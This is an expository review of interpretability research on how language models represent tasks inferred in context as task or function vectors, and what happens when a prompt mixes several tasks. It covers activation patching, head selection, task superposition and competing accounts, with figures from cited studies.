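# Task vectors when a prompt contains several in-context tasks: addition, interference and capacity

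## In-context learning and three ways to hold several tasks

In-context learning is a language model's ability to perform a task it infers from its prompt, without any change to the model's weights (the numbers set by training). *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) uses the prompt "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", which a model can continue with "Yellow". The input-output pairs are called demonstrations, and the last input, which the model must answer, is called the query.

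In 2023 researchers found that a model often represents the task it infers from a prompt as a single vector, called a task vector, and that copying this vector into another run makes the model do the same task there. Each prompt they extracted a vector from contained only one task. It is much less clear what the vector should contain when a prompt has several tasks. The evidence so far comes mostly from small, artificial tasks with one-word answers, on models whose weights are public, because experimenters need access to the internal states. It is mostly unknown how well the findings apply to the long, loosely specified jobs that people now give to AI agents.

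Consider a prompt that mixes three tasks:

> France → Paris, Japan → Japanese, Kenya → K, Egypt → Cairo, Greece → Greek, Peru → P, Italy →

Each demonstration maps a country to its capital, its language or its first letter. A prompt with demonstrations from two or more tasks is a mixed prompt, and a task's mixing proportion is its share of the demonstrations, here one third for each task. "Rome", "Italian" and "I" all fit the query "Italy", and nothing in the prompt favours one of them.

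### From tokens to probabilities

A language model first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four, according to *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026), an introduction to these methods for non-experts. The model turns each token into a vector and passes it through a stack of layers, each of which reads from the vector and adds to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector at each token position the residual stream, and describes it as a communication channel between layers that does no processing itself. It has hundreds of dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones.

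At the last token, the state h after layer ℓ is a plain sum, which Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write in this form:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + m(ℓ) + a₁(ℓ) + a₂(ℓ) + …

Here m is the output of a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. The a terms are the outputs of the attention heads, which move information between positions. Because all these contributions are added together, it is reasonable to ask whether the contributions of two tasks also add.

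An attention head computes a query vector (unrelated to the query at the end of a prompt) from the residual stream at the current position. It also computes a key vector and a value vector from the current position and each earlier one. The head scores each key by its match with the query vector and converts the scores into weights that sum to one. It then adds the weighted average of the values, after a further linear step, to the residual stream at the current position. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, liken the keys to labels that describe what each position holds, and the values to the content itself. At the final arrow of the country prompt, a head that spreads its weight over "Paris", "Japanese" and "K" therefore adds a blend of what those three positions hold. The architecture builds in some averaging across demonstrations,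 whatever the tasks are.

After the last layer, the model converts the final state into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by taking the exponential of each logit and dividing it by the sum of all the exponentials. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and runs again.

Because the softmax uses an exponential, adding logits multiplies probabilities, so averaging the logits for two tasks does not average their probabilities. Suppose one set of logits gives "Rome" 98 per cent and "Italian" and an unrelated word 1 per cent each, while a second set swaps the figures for "Rome" and "Italian". Averaging the probabilities leaves the unrelated word at 1 per cent. Averaging the logits and then applying the softmax gives "Rome" and "Italian" about 47.6 per cent each and raises the unrelated word to 4.8 per cent.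 Even a perfect average inside the model therefore need not produce an average of the answers, and the nonlinear layers between the task vector and the output can distort it further.

### Activation patching

An activation is the vector that the model holds at a given layer and position. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the basic technique of overwriting some activations during one run with activations saved from a run on a different input, then observing the effect on the output. Other names for this technique include causal tracing, interchange intervention and causal mediation analysis.

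Lincroft and colleagues illustrate activation patching with two landmarks. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". They then run the Colosseum prompt again, but replace the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes to "Paris", that activation was sufficient to transfer the behaviour. If it stays "Rome", the relevant information was somewhere else. This is stronger evidence than a readout gives, because a classifier trained on a model's activations may recover information that later layers never use.

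To extract a task vector, researchers run the model on a prompt that contains only one task, such as "France → Paris, Egypt → Cairo, Peru →", and save the residual-stream state at the last arrow in a middle layer. They then replace the state at the arrow in the bare prompt "Italy →" with the saved one. If the model now answers "Rome", the saved state encoded the task. Todd and colleagues build a similar vector, called a function vector, by summing the average outputs of a small set of attention heads. They add it to the residual stream instead of overwriting the existing state. This difference matters more when a prompt contains several tasks, because overwriting also deletes any information the old state held about the other tasks.

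### Several tasks, but in what sense?

Researchers use phrases like "multiple tasks at once" for at least three different situations, and a result from one may not hold in another.

The country prompt is an example of the situation in which several answers compete for the same place. Xiong, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, ran a very similar prompt, in which the tasks were to name a country's capital, name its continent or capitalise its name, with 20 demonstrations of each in random order. They found that models often give real probability to the correct answers of more than one task in a single forward pass (one run through the layers), and they named this task superposition. They summarise the idea in a formula:

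P(output | prompt) ≈ Σ P(output | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt), summed over the tasks

If a model did each task perfectly and gave each a weight of one third, "Rome", "Italian" and "I" would each get a third of the probability. That would be perfect calibration, where the probability of each task's answer matches the task's mixing proportion. Xiong and colleagues call the formula an over-simplification, and it describes only the model's output, so several internal mechanisms could satisfy it. Once the model has produced a first token, such as "Rome" for the capitals task, it tends to continue with that task alone, which they call generation collapse.

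A prompt can instead ask for several tasks in turn, each with its own output. A demonstration might read "France, Japan, Kenya → Paris, Japanese, K", followed by the query "Italy, Greece, Peru →". The one right answer is "Rome, Greek, P". Each item's position in the list determines which task applies, so the tasks do not compete for the same token. It is an open question whether the state at the arrow already holds all three tasks or only the next one. Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of this kind, which they call mixed-generation tasks, in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*.

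In the remaining situation, which psychologists call a dual task, the model must do two unrelated tasks over the same stretch of text. *A Dual-Task Paradigm to Investigate Sentence Comprehension Strategies in Language Models* (2026) bases its design on a test of human working memory in which people check a sum such as "(3 × 4) + 11 = 20?" while memorising a word, and after several rounds recall the words in order. Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026), in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, added side tasks to reasoning questions on five open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters. Keeping a three-word sequence in memory lowered average accuracy on analogy puzzles from 45.0 to 38.5 per cent but made no difference to mathematical word problems (88.3 per cent without it, 88.5 with it). Counting a keyword lowered accuracy on the word problems by about six points.

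A side job also makes the prompt longer, which may itself hurt performance. To control for this, Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, measured how long a row of identical items a model can count exactly, then repeated the measurement with other work placed before the row. In claude-sonnet-5, following a chain of pointers cut the countable length to 0.67 of its usual value, while control material of matched length left it at 0.90 or above. In gemini-3.7-flash, the worst side job cut it to 0.81, which was not statistically distinguishable from the control at 0.91. Dai and Fan acknowledge that their evidence for a shared limit comes from only one kind of load per model and does not distinguish a common resource from other ways two jobs might interfere. These studies concern how much work a model can handle at once rather than task vectors, so they bear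 only indirectly on whether vectors add.

### Two terms with two meanings

"Task vector" has more than one meaning, as Hendel and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Ilharco and colleagues had coined the term for a direction in weight space, computed by subtracting a model's original weights from its weights after fine-tuning on a task. Adding two of these vectors to the original model is a way of merging skills. A weight-space vector changes the model for every prompt, whereas a task vector in the activation sense exists at one position during one run and requires no fine-tuning.

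Weight-space vectors can also interfere, but a separate literature covers this. Zhu, Li and Cai (2026), in *When Do Task Vectors Interfere?*, compared merged models with the prediction that the two changes simply add, and measured the departure as a share of how far merging had moved the model's outputs. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters tested on code prompts, the share was about six points higher for code merged with safety than for code merged with mathematics. There was no such gap on mathematics prompts. These results don't show what happens when one unmodified model reads a mixed prompt. From here on, "task vector" means the activation kind unless labelled "weight-space".

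*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) uses "superposition" to mean that a network stores more features, or learned concepts, than it has dimensions. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be exactly perpendicular to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular ones can grow exponentially with n. One of the paper's toy models fits five features into two dimensions as the points of a pentagon. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because activating one looks like a slight activation of its neighbours. The network can tolerate this interference when features are sparse, meaning that few are active at the same time.

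Feature superposition concerns how a network stores concepts, while task superposition concerns how answers to different tasks share probability in its output. A model could show either without the other. The two are still plausibly linked, because a mixed prompt may activate several task directions at once, and features stored in overlapping directions interfere when they are active together.

### Three accounts

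There are three main accounts of what the task vector contains when several tasks are present.

- On the weighted-average account, which Xiong and colleagues support, a mixed prompt produces roughly a convex combination of the single-task vectors (a weighted average whose weights are non-negative and sum to one), with weights that follow the mixing proportions.
- On the belief account, which Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026), in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*, develop with small transformers trained from scratch, the weights are the model's probabilities, given the text so far, that each task is the one behind it.
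- On the just-in-time account of Li and colleagues, a usable task vector forms only shortly before the model needs it, and often covers only the next self-contained piece of work.

The weighted-average and belief accounts can use the same formula for the hidden state but make different predictions. For example, if a prompt has twice as many capital demonstrations as language demonstrations, weights that follow the mixing proportions stay at two thirds and one third however long the prompt is. But if the weights represent a belief that one task produced the whole prompt, with occasional errors, the weight on capitals should get closer to one as more demonstrations are added at the same ratio.

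The just-in-time account is harder to compare with the other two because its evidence on several tasks comes from prompts where the model does the tasks one after another. It could be right about those prompts even if the model uses some kind of average when several answers are possible for the same token.

The accounts predict different effects from adding task vectors. Suppose someone adds the vector for capitals to the vector for first letters and patches the sum into "Italy →". If the sum mixes the tasks, the model should divide its probability between "Rome" and "I". If the sum chains them, the model should answer "R", the first letter of the capital. If the two vectors instead came from different demonstrations of the same task, adding them might only pool the evidence and make one answer more certain.

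They also differ on where interference arises. Interference here means that another task's presence lowers accuracy or shifts probability to wrong answers. The vectors may overlap, the attention heads that assemble them may have to divide their weight among demonstrations of different tasks, or the later layers may be unable to carry out two computations on one state. Finally, they differ on how much runs in parallel. An average can in principle include any number of tasks, though each task's share shrinks as others are added, while a vector that covers only the next piece of work leaves the rest to other positions and later steps.

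## How a single task is found in a single activation vector

To tell whether a mixed prompt produces an average of task vectors, researchers first need to measure the vector for each task alone. Hendel et al. and Todd et al. independently developed methods for this in 2023. Later work has kept both methods but interprets the resulting vectors differently.

### Copying the state at the last arrow

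Hendel and colleagues start from the idea that in-context learning has two stages. The model first compresses the demonstrations S into a vector θ, then applies the rule in θ to the query x without going back to the demonstrations. They write this as:

T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

T is the model's ordinary output on the full prompt, A is the stage that computes θ from the demonstrations, and f is the stage that applies it. In this account, at the last arrow in the prompt, the layers up to some layer L compute θ and the remaining layers use it.

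In an ordinary run, these stages can mix. The lower layers can attend to the query, so the state at the arrow might hold the answer to that query instead of a general rule. The upper layers can attend to the demonstrations, so they might not use θ at all. Hendel and colleagues solve the first problem by ending the demonstration prompt with an unrelated "dummy" query, such as "Plum →". They save the state at the last arrow after layer L and patch it into a bare prompt, such as "Corn →", at the same layer. This solves the second problem because the bare prompt has no demonstrations.

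The saved state cannot contain the answer for "Corn", because the model had not yet seen that word. If the model still answers "Yellow", the rule must have come from the saved state. Hendel and colleagues also tried blocking attention to the query instead of using a dummy query, but this performed poorly.

They tested seven models from the LLaMA, GPT-J and Pythia families, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The 18 tasks covered letter and list manipulation, translation, grammar and factual knowledge, all with one-token answers. They chose L for each model on separate development data, and accuracy peaked at a similar intermediate layer in all of them. The patched runs kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the few-shot baseline, which is the models' accuracy with demonstrations in the prompt. With neither demonstrations nor a patch (the zero-shot baseline), the models reached only 10 to 20 per cent.

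Accuracy on individual tasks varied widely around these averages. On country capitals, LLaMA 13B scored 84 per cent with the patch, 86 per cent with demonstrations and 17 per cent with neither. But on converting letters to lower case, GPT-J scored only 46 per cent with the patch, compared with 100 per cent with demonstrations. On translating English into Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 26 per cent with the patch and 76 per cent with demonstrations. The patch did better than demonstrations on a few tasks. For example, GPT-J named the next letter of the alphabet 100 per cent of the time with the patch and 86 per cent with demonstrations. Some tasks are poor tests because the model does them by default. LLaMA 30B picked the first item from a list 96 per cent of the time with neither demonstrations nor the patch.

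The vector for a given task is fairly stable. Using LLaMA 7B, Hendel and colleagues extracted 50 vectors per task, varying the demonstrations and the dummy query. Vectors for the same task were closer to each other than to those for other tasks, and each task's vectors formed a separate cluster when plotted in two dimensions. The weighted-average account depends on this stability, because an average of two task vectors is well defined only if each task has a reasonably consistent vector.

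### Building a vector from attention heads

Todd and colleagues began with something similar. They averaged the state at the last token over many antonym prompts and added the average to a prompt with no demonstrations. At layer 12 of GPT-J, this produced the right antonym 24.3 per cent of the time. The full state contains much besides the task, so they looked for the attention heads that carry the task information and discarded the rest. Their method works as follows:

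1. For each head j in layer ℓ, average its output at the last token over many correct prompts for task t. Call this average ā(ℓ, j, t).
2. Make corrupted prompts p̃ by shuffling the answers among the demonstrations, so that "France" might go with "Cairo" and "Egypt" with "Paris". These prompts have the right format and vocabulary but no consistent rule.
3. Run the model on a corrupted prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the right answer y increases. This is the head's causal indirect effect:

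   CIE(ℓ, j) = f(p̃ with a(ℓ, j) replaced by ā(ℓ, j, t))[y] − f(p̃)[y]

4. Average this effect over all the corrupted prompts and all the tasks, and keep the heads with the highest scores.
5. Add up the average outputs of those heads for task t. The sum is the function vector:

   v(t) = Σ ā(ℓ, j, t), summed over the chosen heads

6. Add v(t) to the state at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers.

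The method keeps about 2 per cent of the heads, which is 10 of 448 in GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. Step 4 averages over tasks, so the chosen heads are the same for every task and only their outputs differ. These heads attend mostly to the answers in the demonstrations, so in a mixed prompt the same few heads would have to process answers from different tasks.

Todd and colleagues tested the vectors on six main tasks: antonyms, capitalisation, country capitals, English to French, past tense and plurals. The table gives average percentage accuracy before and after adding the function vector.

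| Model | Shuffled answers, before | Shuffled answers, after | No demonstrations, before | No demonstrations, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 39.1 | 90.8 | 5.5 | 57.5 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 32.5 | 90.7 | 6.7 | 57.1 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 52.3 | 96.5 | 8.2 | 83.8 |

They counted only queries that the model had answered correctly with ten proper demonstrations, so the few-shot baseline is 100 per cent by construction. The figures therefore can't be compared directly with those of Hendel and colleagues. On 34 further tasks, accuracy without demonstrations was 46.1 per cent for GPT-J and 74.2 per cent for Llama 2 70B. The vectors did much better on shuffled prompts than on prompts without demonstrations, probably because a shuffled prompt still shows what kind of answer to give, so the vector only has to supply the relation.

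Function vectors also work in ordinary sentences. Adding the antonym vector to 'The word "x" means' raised GPT-J's rate of producing antonyms from 1.5 to 55.2 per cent. The rate reached 52.7 per cent even when the sentence was a prompt for a synonym, so the vector can override the prompt.

A function vector carries more than a list of likely answers. Converting the capitals vector directly into token scores puts "Moscow", "Bangkok" and "Paris" among the top tokens. To test whether this list is enough, Todd and colleagues constructed new vectors that produced the same scores for the top 100 tokens. When these replaced the original vectors, accuracy fell from 83.2 to 58.1 per cent for capitals and from 48.2 to 4.8 per cent for antonyms. Function vectors also lose most of their effect when added in late layers, which suggests that they trigger computation in the layers that follow. Todd and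 colleagues also added and subtracted vectors for different tasks, with mixed success.

Their method averages over many prompts, which removes anything specific to one prompt. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) instead extracts a separate function vector from each prompt and adds it to an uninformative prompt to test whether it is enough to restore the task.

### Putting one task's vector into another task's prompt

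In the basic patching experiment, the second run contains no demonstrations, so the model can get the task only from the vector. Hendel and colleagues also tested prompts whose demonstrations conflict with the vector. They took pairs of tasks, A and B, that accept the same inputs but require different outputs. They gave the model demonstrations of task A, then overwrote the state at the last arrow with a vector for task B. For example, with demonstrations of "next letter" and a vector for "convert to upper case", the query "d" should give "e" if the demonstrations determine the output and "D" if the vector does.

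| Task A (demonstrated) | Task B (patched in) | Accuracy on A, no patch | Accuracy on B, with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | To upper case | 92% | 77% |
| Last item of a list | First item of a list | 95% | 78% |
| Present to past tense | Present tense to "-ing" form | 96% | 95% |

In all three pairs, the model mostly did task B, the task in the patched vector, even though its upper layers could still attend to every demonstration of task A. Hendel and colleagues conclude that the model relies mainly on the task vector. They attribute the lower accuracy on B to the usual loss from patching, and possibly to the demonstrations of A.

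If the output of the upper layers depends largely on the state at the last arrow, those layers do not normally select a task by attending to the demonstrations again. Any blend of two tasks in a mixed prompt should therefore already be present in that state by the middle layers.

However, the patching experiment does not show that one task must exclude another. The patch overwrote the state, so the vectors for A and B were never in it together. The prompt also demonstrated only one task, and the experimenters introduced the conflicting one. With a mixed prompt, the model instead computes a single state from both sets of demonstrations.

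The two tasks may coexist more than the headline result suggests, because accuracy on B counts only the model's top answer, and task A's answer could still have had a substantial share of the probability. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between kinds of error. In the first pair, 23 per cent of the answers were wrong for task B. If most of those were the next letter, task A was still influencing the output, but if they were unrelated letters, the patch had damaged the run.

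Another problem with the list pair is that the three LLaMA models picked the first item 77 to 96 per cent of the time with no demonstrations. In those models, the patch could succeed just by erasing "last item", since the model would then pick the first item by default. Patching in a neutral state would be a good control.

*Causality ≠ Invariance* (Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson, 2026) reports an experiment closer to a real mixed prompt. Each prompt had three demonstrations of one relation, such as antonyms, followed by two of English-to-French translation. The researchers added a function vector for the first relation without deleting anything. Without the vector, Llama 3.1 70B answered the query "salty" with a probability of 49 per cent on the start of the French translation and 2 per cent on "sweet". Adding the antonym vector raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points.

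The two tasks did not share the probability equally, though. The five tokens that gained most, all English words or word pieces, gained a combined 83 percentage points, so the French answer can have kept at most about 17 per cent. Opiełka and colleagues tried several strengths for the added vector and reported the most effective, a choice that favours the added task. A lower strength might have left the two answers closer in probability.

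These function vectors also encoded the format of the prompts they came from. An antonym vector from French prompts pushed the model towards French antonyms. One from multiple-choice prompts raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points, because the answers in those prompts began with one. For the same relation, a vector from open-ended prompts was nearly perpendicular to one from multiple-choice prompts. Vectors from the same question type had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 in Llama 3.1 70B, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Most of a function vector's direction can therefore reflect the format, and two tasks shown in the same format may have very similar vectors. A high similarity between a mixed prompt's vector and a single task's vector is weak evidence that the mixed vector encodes that task, unless the experimenters first remove the part that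 comes from the shared format.

### Which heads the model needs

The shuffled-prompt test shows which heads can restore a task, but not whether the model would fail without them. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) tested this in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* by disabling heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters.

Researchers have compared function-vector heads with induction heads, which many had considered the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of the token that followed it. For example, if the model splits "Paris" into "Par" and "is", an induction head would raise the probability of "is" after "Paris … Par". This is enough to continue a repeated sequence but not, by itself, to infer a rule such as "give the capital".

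In seven of the 12 models, the top 2 per cent of induction heads and the top 2 per cent of function-vector heads had no heads in common. In the other five, the overlap was 5 to 15 per cent. But heads' induction and function-vector scores were correlated. In most models the function-vector heads were at around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked similarly high for function-vector effects. Disabling the strongest induction heads could therefore also disable some of the function-vector mechanism.

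To separate the effects of induction heads and function-vector heads, Yin and Steinhardt disabled each type while sparing the top heads of the other. They replaced each disabled head's output with its average over the task data, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations per prompt. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads this way reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads still caused a large drop, and the difference between the two effects grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two types of head mattered about equally.

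Earlier studies reached a different conclusion partly because they measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Induction heads matter more for that measure in most of the models. Yin and Steinhardt also followed seven Pythia models through training. Induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started out with high induction scores, but no induction head started out as a function-vector head. Yin and Steinhardt speculate that induction, the simpler mechanism, helps the model learn the more complex function-vector mechanism.

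This is better evidence than patching alone that models need function-vector heads. However, it applies only to the heads, which may do more than contribute to the task vector.

The chosen heads don't all help, either. In *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, Wang (2026) examined three small Pythia models on tasks where a hidden rule labels pairs of numbers A or B. Some of the task-sensitive heads supported the right label and others suppressed it. Removing the suppressing heads raised accuracy by 2.4 to 6.8 points in all six combinations of model and task. In one combination, removing either group alone had a clear effect but removing both had almost none, because their effects had been cancelling out. One group suppressed right answers on one of the rule tasks but supported them on antonyms. If that happens in larger models too, a head that helps with one task in a mixed prompt could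 hinder another.

Unlike Todd and colleagues, Wang selected heads by their direct contribution to the output. The models were also not very good at the tasks. In the combination with the largest gain, accuracy rose only from 54.6 to 61.4 per cent with two possible answers. It is too early to assume that the function vectors of larger models contain the same mix of helpful and harmful heads.

### Choosing heads without corrupted prompts

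Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, found a cheaper way to choose heads. They first measure how much attention each head pays, on average over a large body of text, from one vocabulary token to another. This gives a prediction, called the mean field, of what the head would usually write at a token such as the colon before an answer. They then run the model on prompts for a task and compute the difference for each head:

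r = (average output at the colon on the task's prompts) − (mean-field prediction for a colon)

A head with a long r vector does something that the token alone doesn't explain. Adler and colleagues keep the ten heads with the longest r vectors and add those vectors up. This takes one forward pass per prompt, whereas the older method has to patch every head in turn.

On GPT-J, the two methods shared four to seven of their ten heads, and the resulting vectors worked equally well. On Gemma-2-2B, they shared only two or three, and neither method was consistently better. The table shows accuracy on queries without demonstrations when Adler and colleagues summed either the raw head outputs or the r vectors.

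| Task (Gemma-2-2B) | Patching-selected heads, raw | Patching-selected heads, r | Mean-field-selected heads, raw | Mean-field-selected heads, r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 0.57 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Capital | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Past tense | 0.47 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Language | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Currency | 0.07 | 0.38 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

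In the past-tense row, two sets of ten heads, with only three in common and mostly in different layers, both gave vectors that worked about 90 per cent of the time. A working function vector is therefore not necessarily the model's only representation of the task, because others may work as well. The capitals row shows that a failed vector can also be misleading, since someone who had tried only the mean-field heads would have wrongly concluded that Gemma-2-2B has no usable vector for capitals.

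In GPT-2 small, a much weaker model, the vector carried only the category of the answer. After Adler and colleagues added the capitals vector, the model named a capital city for all 120 test queries, but it was almost never the right one. This matters for measuring task superposition, because a model can seem to be doing a task when it has only identified the type of answer.

### Vectors that steer without a readable answer

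The logit lens, a common way to inspect a model's internal state, applies the model's final output step to a state from an earlier layer and shows which tokens score highest. Hendel and colleagues used it on their task vectors and sometimes found words that described the task. For French-to-English translation in LLaMA 13B, the top tokens included "English", with "translate" a little further down. For the capitals task in Pythia 12B, the top tokens were mostly single letters.

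In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) tested how often steering and decoding succeed together, expecting steering to fail where the lens found nothing. The study covered 12 tasks and six Llama, Gemma and Mistral models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Nadaf computed each vector by subtracting the average state on prompts without demonstrations from the average state on prompts with them. These vectors therefore differ from the head-based vectors of Todd and colleagues. Nadaf used the lens to check whether the right answer was among the top ten tokens at each layer of a run without demonstrations or steering. Either method counted as successful if it exceeded 10 per cent.

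Steering with the vector and decoding the answer with the lens both succeeded in 58 of the 72 combinations of task and model, and both failed in one. Only decoding succeeded in three, and only steering succeeded in the other ten. The most striking of these ten was country capitals in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, where adding the vector at layer 4 gave 88 per cent accuracy but the lens never got above 5.6 per cent. Even vectors that steered with over 90 per cent accuracy decoded to meaningless word fragments.

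Nadaf then tried stronger decoders on the ten mismatched cases. In five of them, a small neural network trained to read the answer from the model's states succeeded, with a control to check that it was not just guessing common answers. The information in those five cases was therefore present in a form that the lens could not read. In the other five, no decoder that Nadaf tried could find the answer.

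These figures may overstate the gap between steering and decoding. Steering counted as a success if the right answer appeared anywhere in the first five generated tokens, while the lens test counted the answer only as the next token. An output that began with "the city of" could therefore pass the steering test and fail the lens test. The lens test also used unsteered runs, in which the model may not have been performing the task at all. When Nadaf repeated the lens test after steering, the capitals score in the base Llama model rose only to 7.8 per cent, but the score for naming an object's colour in the instruction-tuned Mistral model rose from 1.2 to 91.8 per cent.

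When a prompt mixes several tasks, researchers cannot count the tasks in a state by decoding it into its top-ranked words, because a task might be present and able to affect the output without any of its answers appearing among them. They need to intervene on the state and see what the model does.

Nadaf's vectors also worked across differently worded prompts, with no significant difference between similar and dissimilar styles. Opiełka and colleagues found that their vectors depended on prompt format, but their prompts changed the language or switched to multiple choice, while Nadaf's were all short English requests for an answer. The two studies also built their vectors differently. A task vector may still work when the wording changes but fail when the form of the answer does.

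### What a successful patch leaves open

A successful patch proves that a vector, inserted at the right position and layer, is sufficient for the rest of the model to do the task without demonstrations. It does not show how much the model normally relies on other routes, because the patched run removes them. The conflict experiment and Yin and Steinhardt's results partly answer this question, but they do not rule out other routes.

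Patching usually lowers accuracy somewhat, which is one reason to expect other routes. The 10 to 20 per cent lost in Hendel and colleagues' results might come from forcing a state into an unfamiliar run, or from task information that the model stores elsewhere. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, found signs of such storage in small transformers trained from scratch to infer a hidden linear function from examples. A patched vector reduced the prediction error from about 1.2, the level of random guessing, to about 0.25, but ordinary in-context learning had an even lower error. In deeper models the vector became less distinct, apparently because task information was spread across layers. When Yang and colleagues put a separator between each input and output, as Hendel and colleagues had done, they found no task vector, so a model can evidently learn in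 context without storing the task in a single state.

Even when a single vector works, it may be the result of a longer process. Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, broke task vectors in Gemma-1 2B into a small number of learned features. The features that triggered a task were active mainly at the arrows, but they depended on features earlier in the prompt that detected completed examples of the task, and disabling those earlier features disabled the triggering ones too. Several tasks that translate into English shared a triggering feature and needed another feature to specify the language, so the vectors for different tasks can have parts in common.

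Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that more complex tasks may need more than one vector, and later work has found some tasks for which extraction fails entirely. This limits what researchers can conclude when they patch a mixed prompt's final state into a bare query and only one task appears. The other task might be gone, or the features that detect it could still be active at the demonstrations, where the model can use them again when it produces the next token.

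## The case that a mixed prompt produces a weighted average of task vectors

Most experiments described so far extracted task vectors from prompts with a single task. In a 2025 paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, Xiong and colleagues instead put several tasks into each prompt and examined both the answers and the vectors. This paper is still the main evidence for the weighted-average account.

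They report that when a prompt mixes several tasks, large models split their probability among the tasks' answers, and that a small model does the same even if it never saw mixed prompts in training. They also find that the task vector from a mixed prompt lies between the vectors for the single tasks, and that patching in an average of two task vectors makes a model give probability to both tasks' answers. The weighted-average account depends mostly on these two findings about vectors.

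### What the formula predicts

In the formula that Xiong and colleagues start from, each task contributes the product of two probabilities to the output. P(task | prompt) is the probability, as the model infers it, that the prompt specifies this task. Call it the task's weight, w. P(output | task, prompt) is the distribution of answers the model would give if it attempted only this task. Let q be the probability of the correct answer in that distribution. If every task has a different correct answer, and no task produces another's answer by mistake, then:

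P(correct answer to task t) ≈ w(t) × q(t)

A correct answer can therefore have a low probability either because its task has little weight or because the model is bad at the task. The probability of wrong answers helps distinguish the two cases. Suppose a prompt mixes three tasks equally, and the model has a q of 0.9 on two of them and 0.3 on the third. If each weight is one third, the correct answers get 30, 30 and 10 per cent, and wrong answers get the remaining 30. If the hard task has no weight and the others have half each, the correct answers get 45, 45 and 0 per cent, and wrong answers get 10.

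The formula does not specify what determines the weights, so a model can fit it without being calibrated.

### How large models answer mixed prompts

Xiong and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, Llama-3 70B and Qwen-1.5 72B on four sets of tasks, with 100 prompts per set. Each prompt contained 20 random demonstrations of every task in the set, 60 or 80 in total, in random order and followed by one query.

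| Tasks in the prompt | Share per task if calibrated | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Add two numbers and answer in numerals, English, French or Spanish | 25% | Llama-3 favoured numerals and Qwen-1.5 favoured English. GPT-3.5 had no strong favourite |
| Give a country's capital, its continent or its name in capital letters | 33% | GPT-3.5 strongly favoured the capital |
| Given two items joined by "@", copy the first, copy the second or add them | 33% | Wrong answers got very little probability |
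| Give a word's first or last letter, in lower or upper case | 25% | All three models gave almost nothing to either last-letter task, and wrong answers got a lot |

In every set, all three models gave a non-negligible median probability to the correct answers for at least two tasks. The split also occurs within single prompts. On one addition prompt with the query "91 + 83 →", Llama-3 70B gave about 52 per cent to "174" and between 11 and 22 per cent to each of the three answers written in words, which left about 2 per cent for everything else.

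That prompt is good evidence of task superposition, but it also shows that the weights can differ a lot from the mixing proportions. Because q cannot exceed one, a probability of 52 per cent requires a weight of at least 0.52 on numerals, about twice their share of the demonstrations. Given the same set of tasks, the models also gave the most probability to different ones, so the bias cannot come from the prompts alone. It may reflect how often each kind of answer appeared in each model's training data.

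The way Xiong and colleagues measured probability could account for a little of the bias. Many answers have several tokens, so they multiplied the probability of the first token by the probability of each later token given the ones before it:

P(answer) = P(u₁ | prompt) × P(u₂ | prompt, u₁) × P(u₃ | prompt, u₁, u₂) × …

This lowers the figure for long answers. If a model gives each of four later tokens a probability of 0.95, the whole answer has only 81 per cent of the probability of its first token. "One hundred and seventy-four" is therefore at a disadvantage to "174". But the effect is far too small to explain Llama-3's preference for numerals, and Qwen-1.5 prefers English words despite it.

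It also means that the tasks compete mainly at the first token on which their answers differ. Xiong and colleagues wrote in a summary for general readers that a model can solve mathematical problems and translate text at the same time. This describes the probabilities the model assigns to possible answers, but a user who samples from them still gets one answer, usually to one task.

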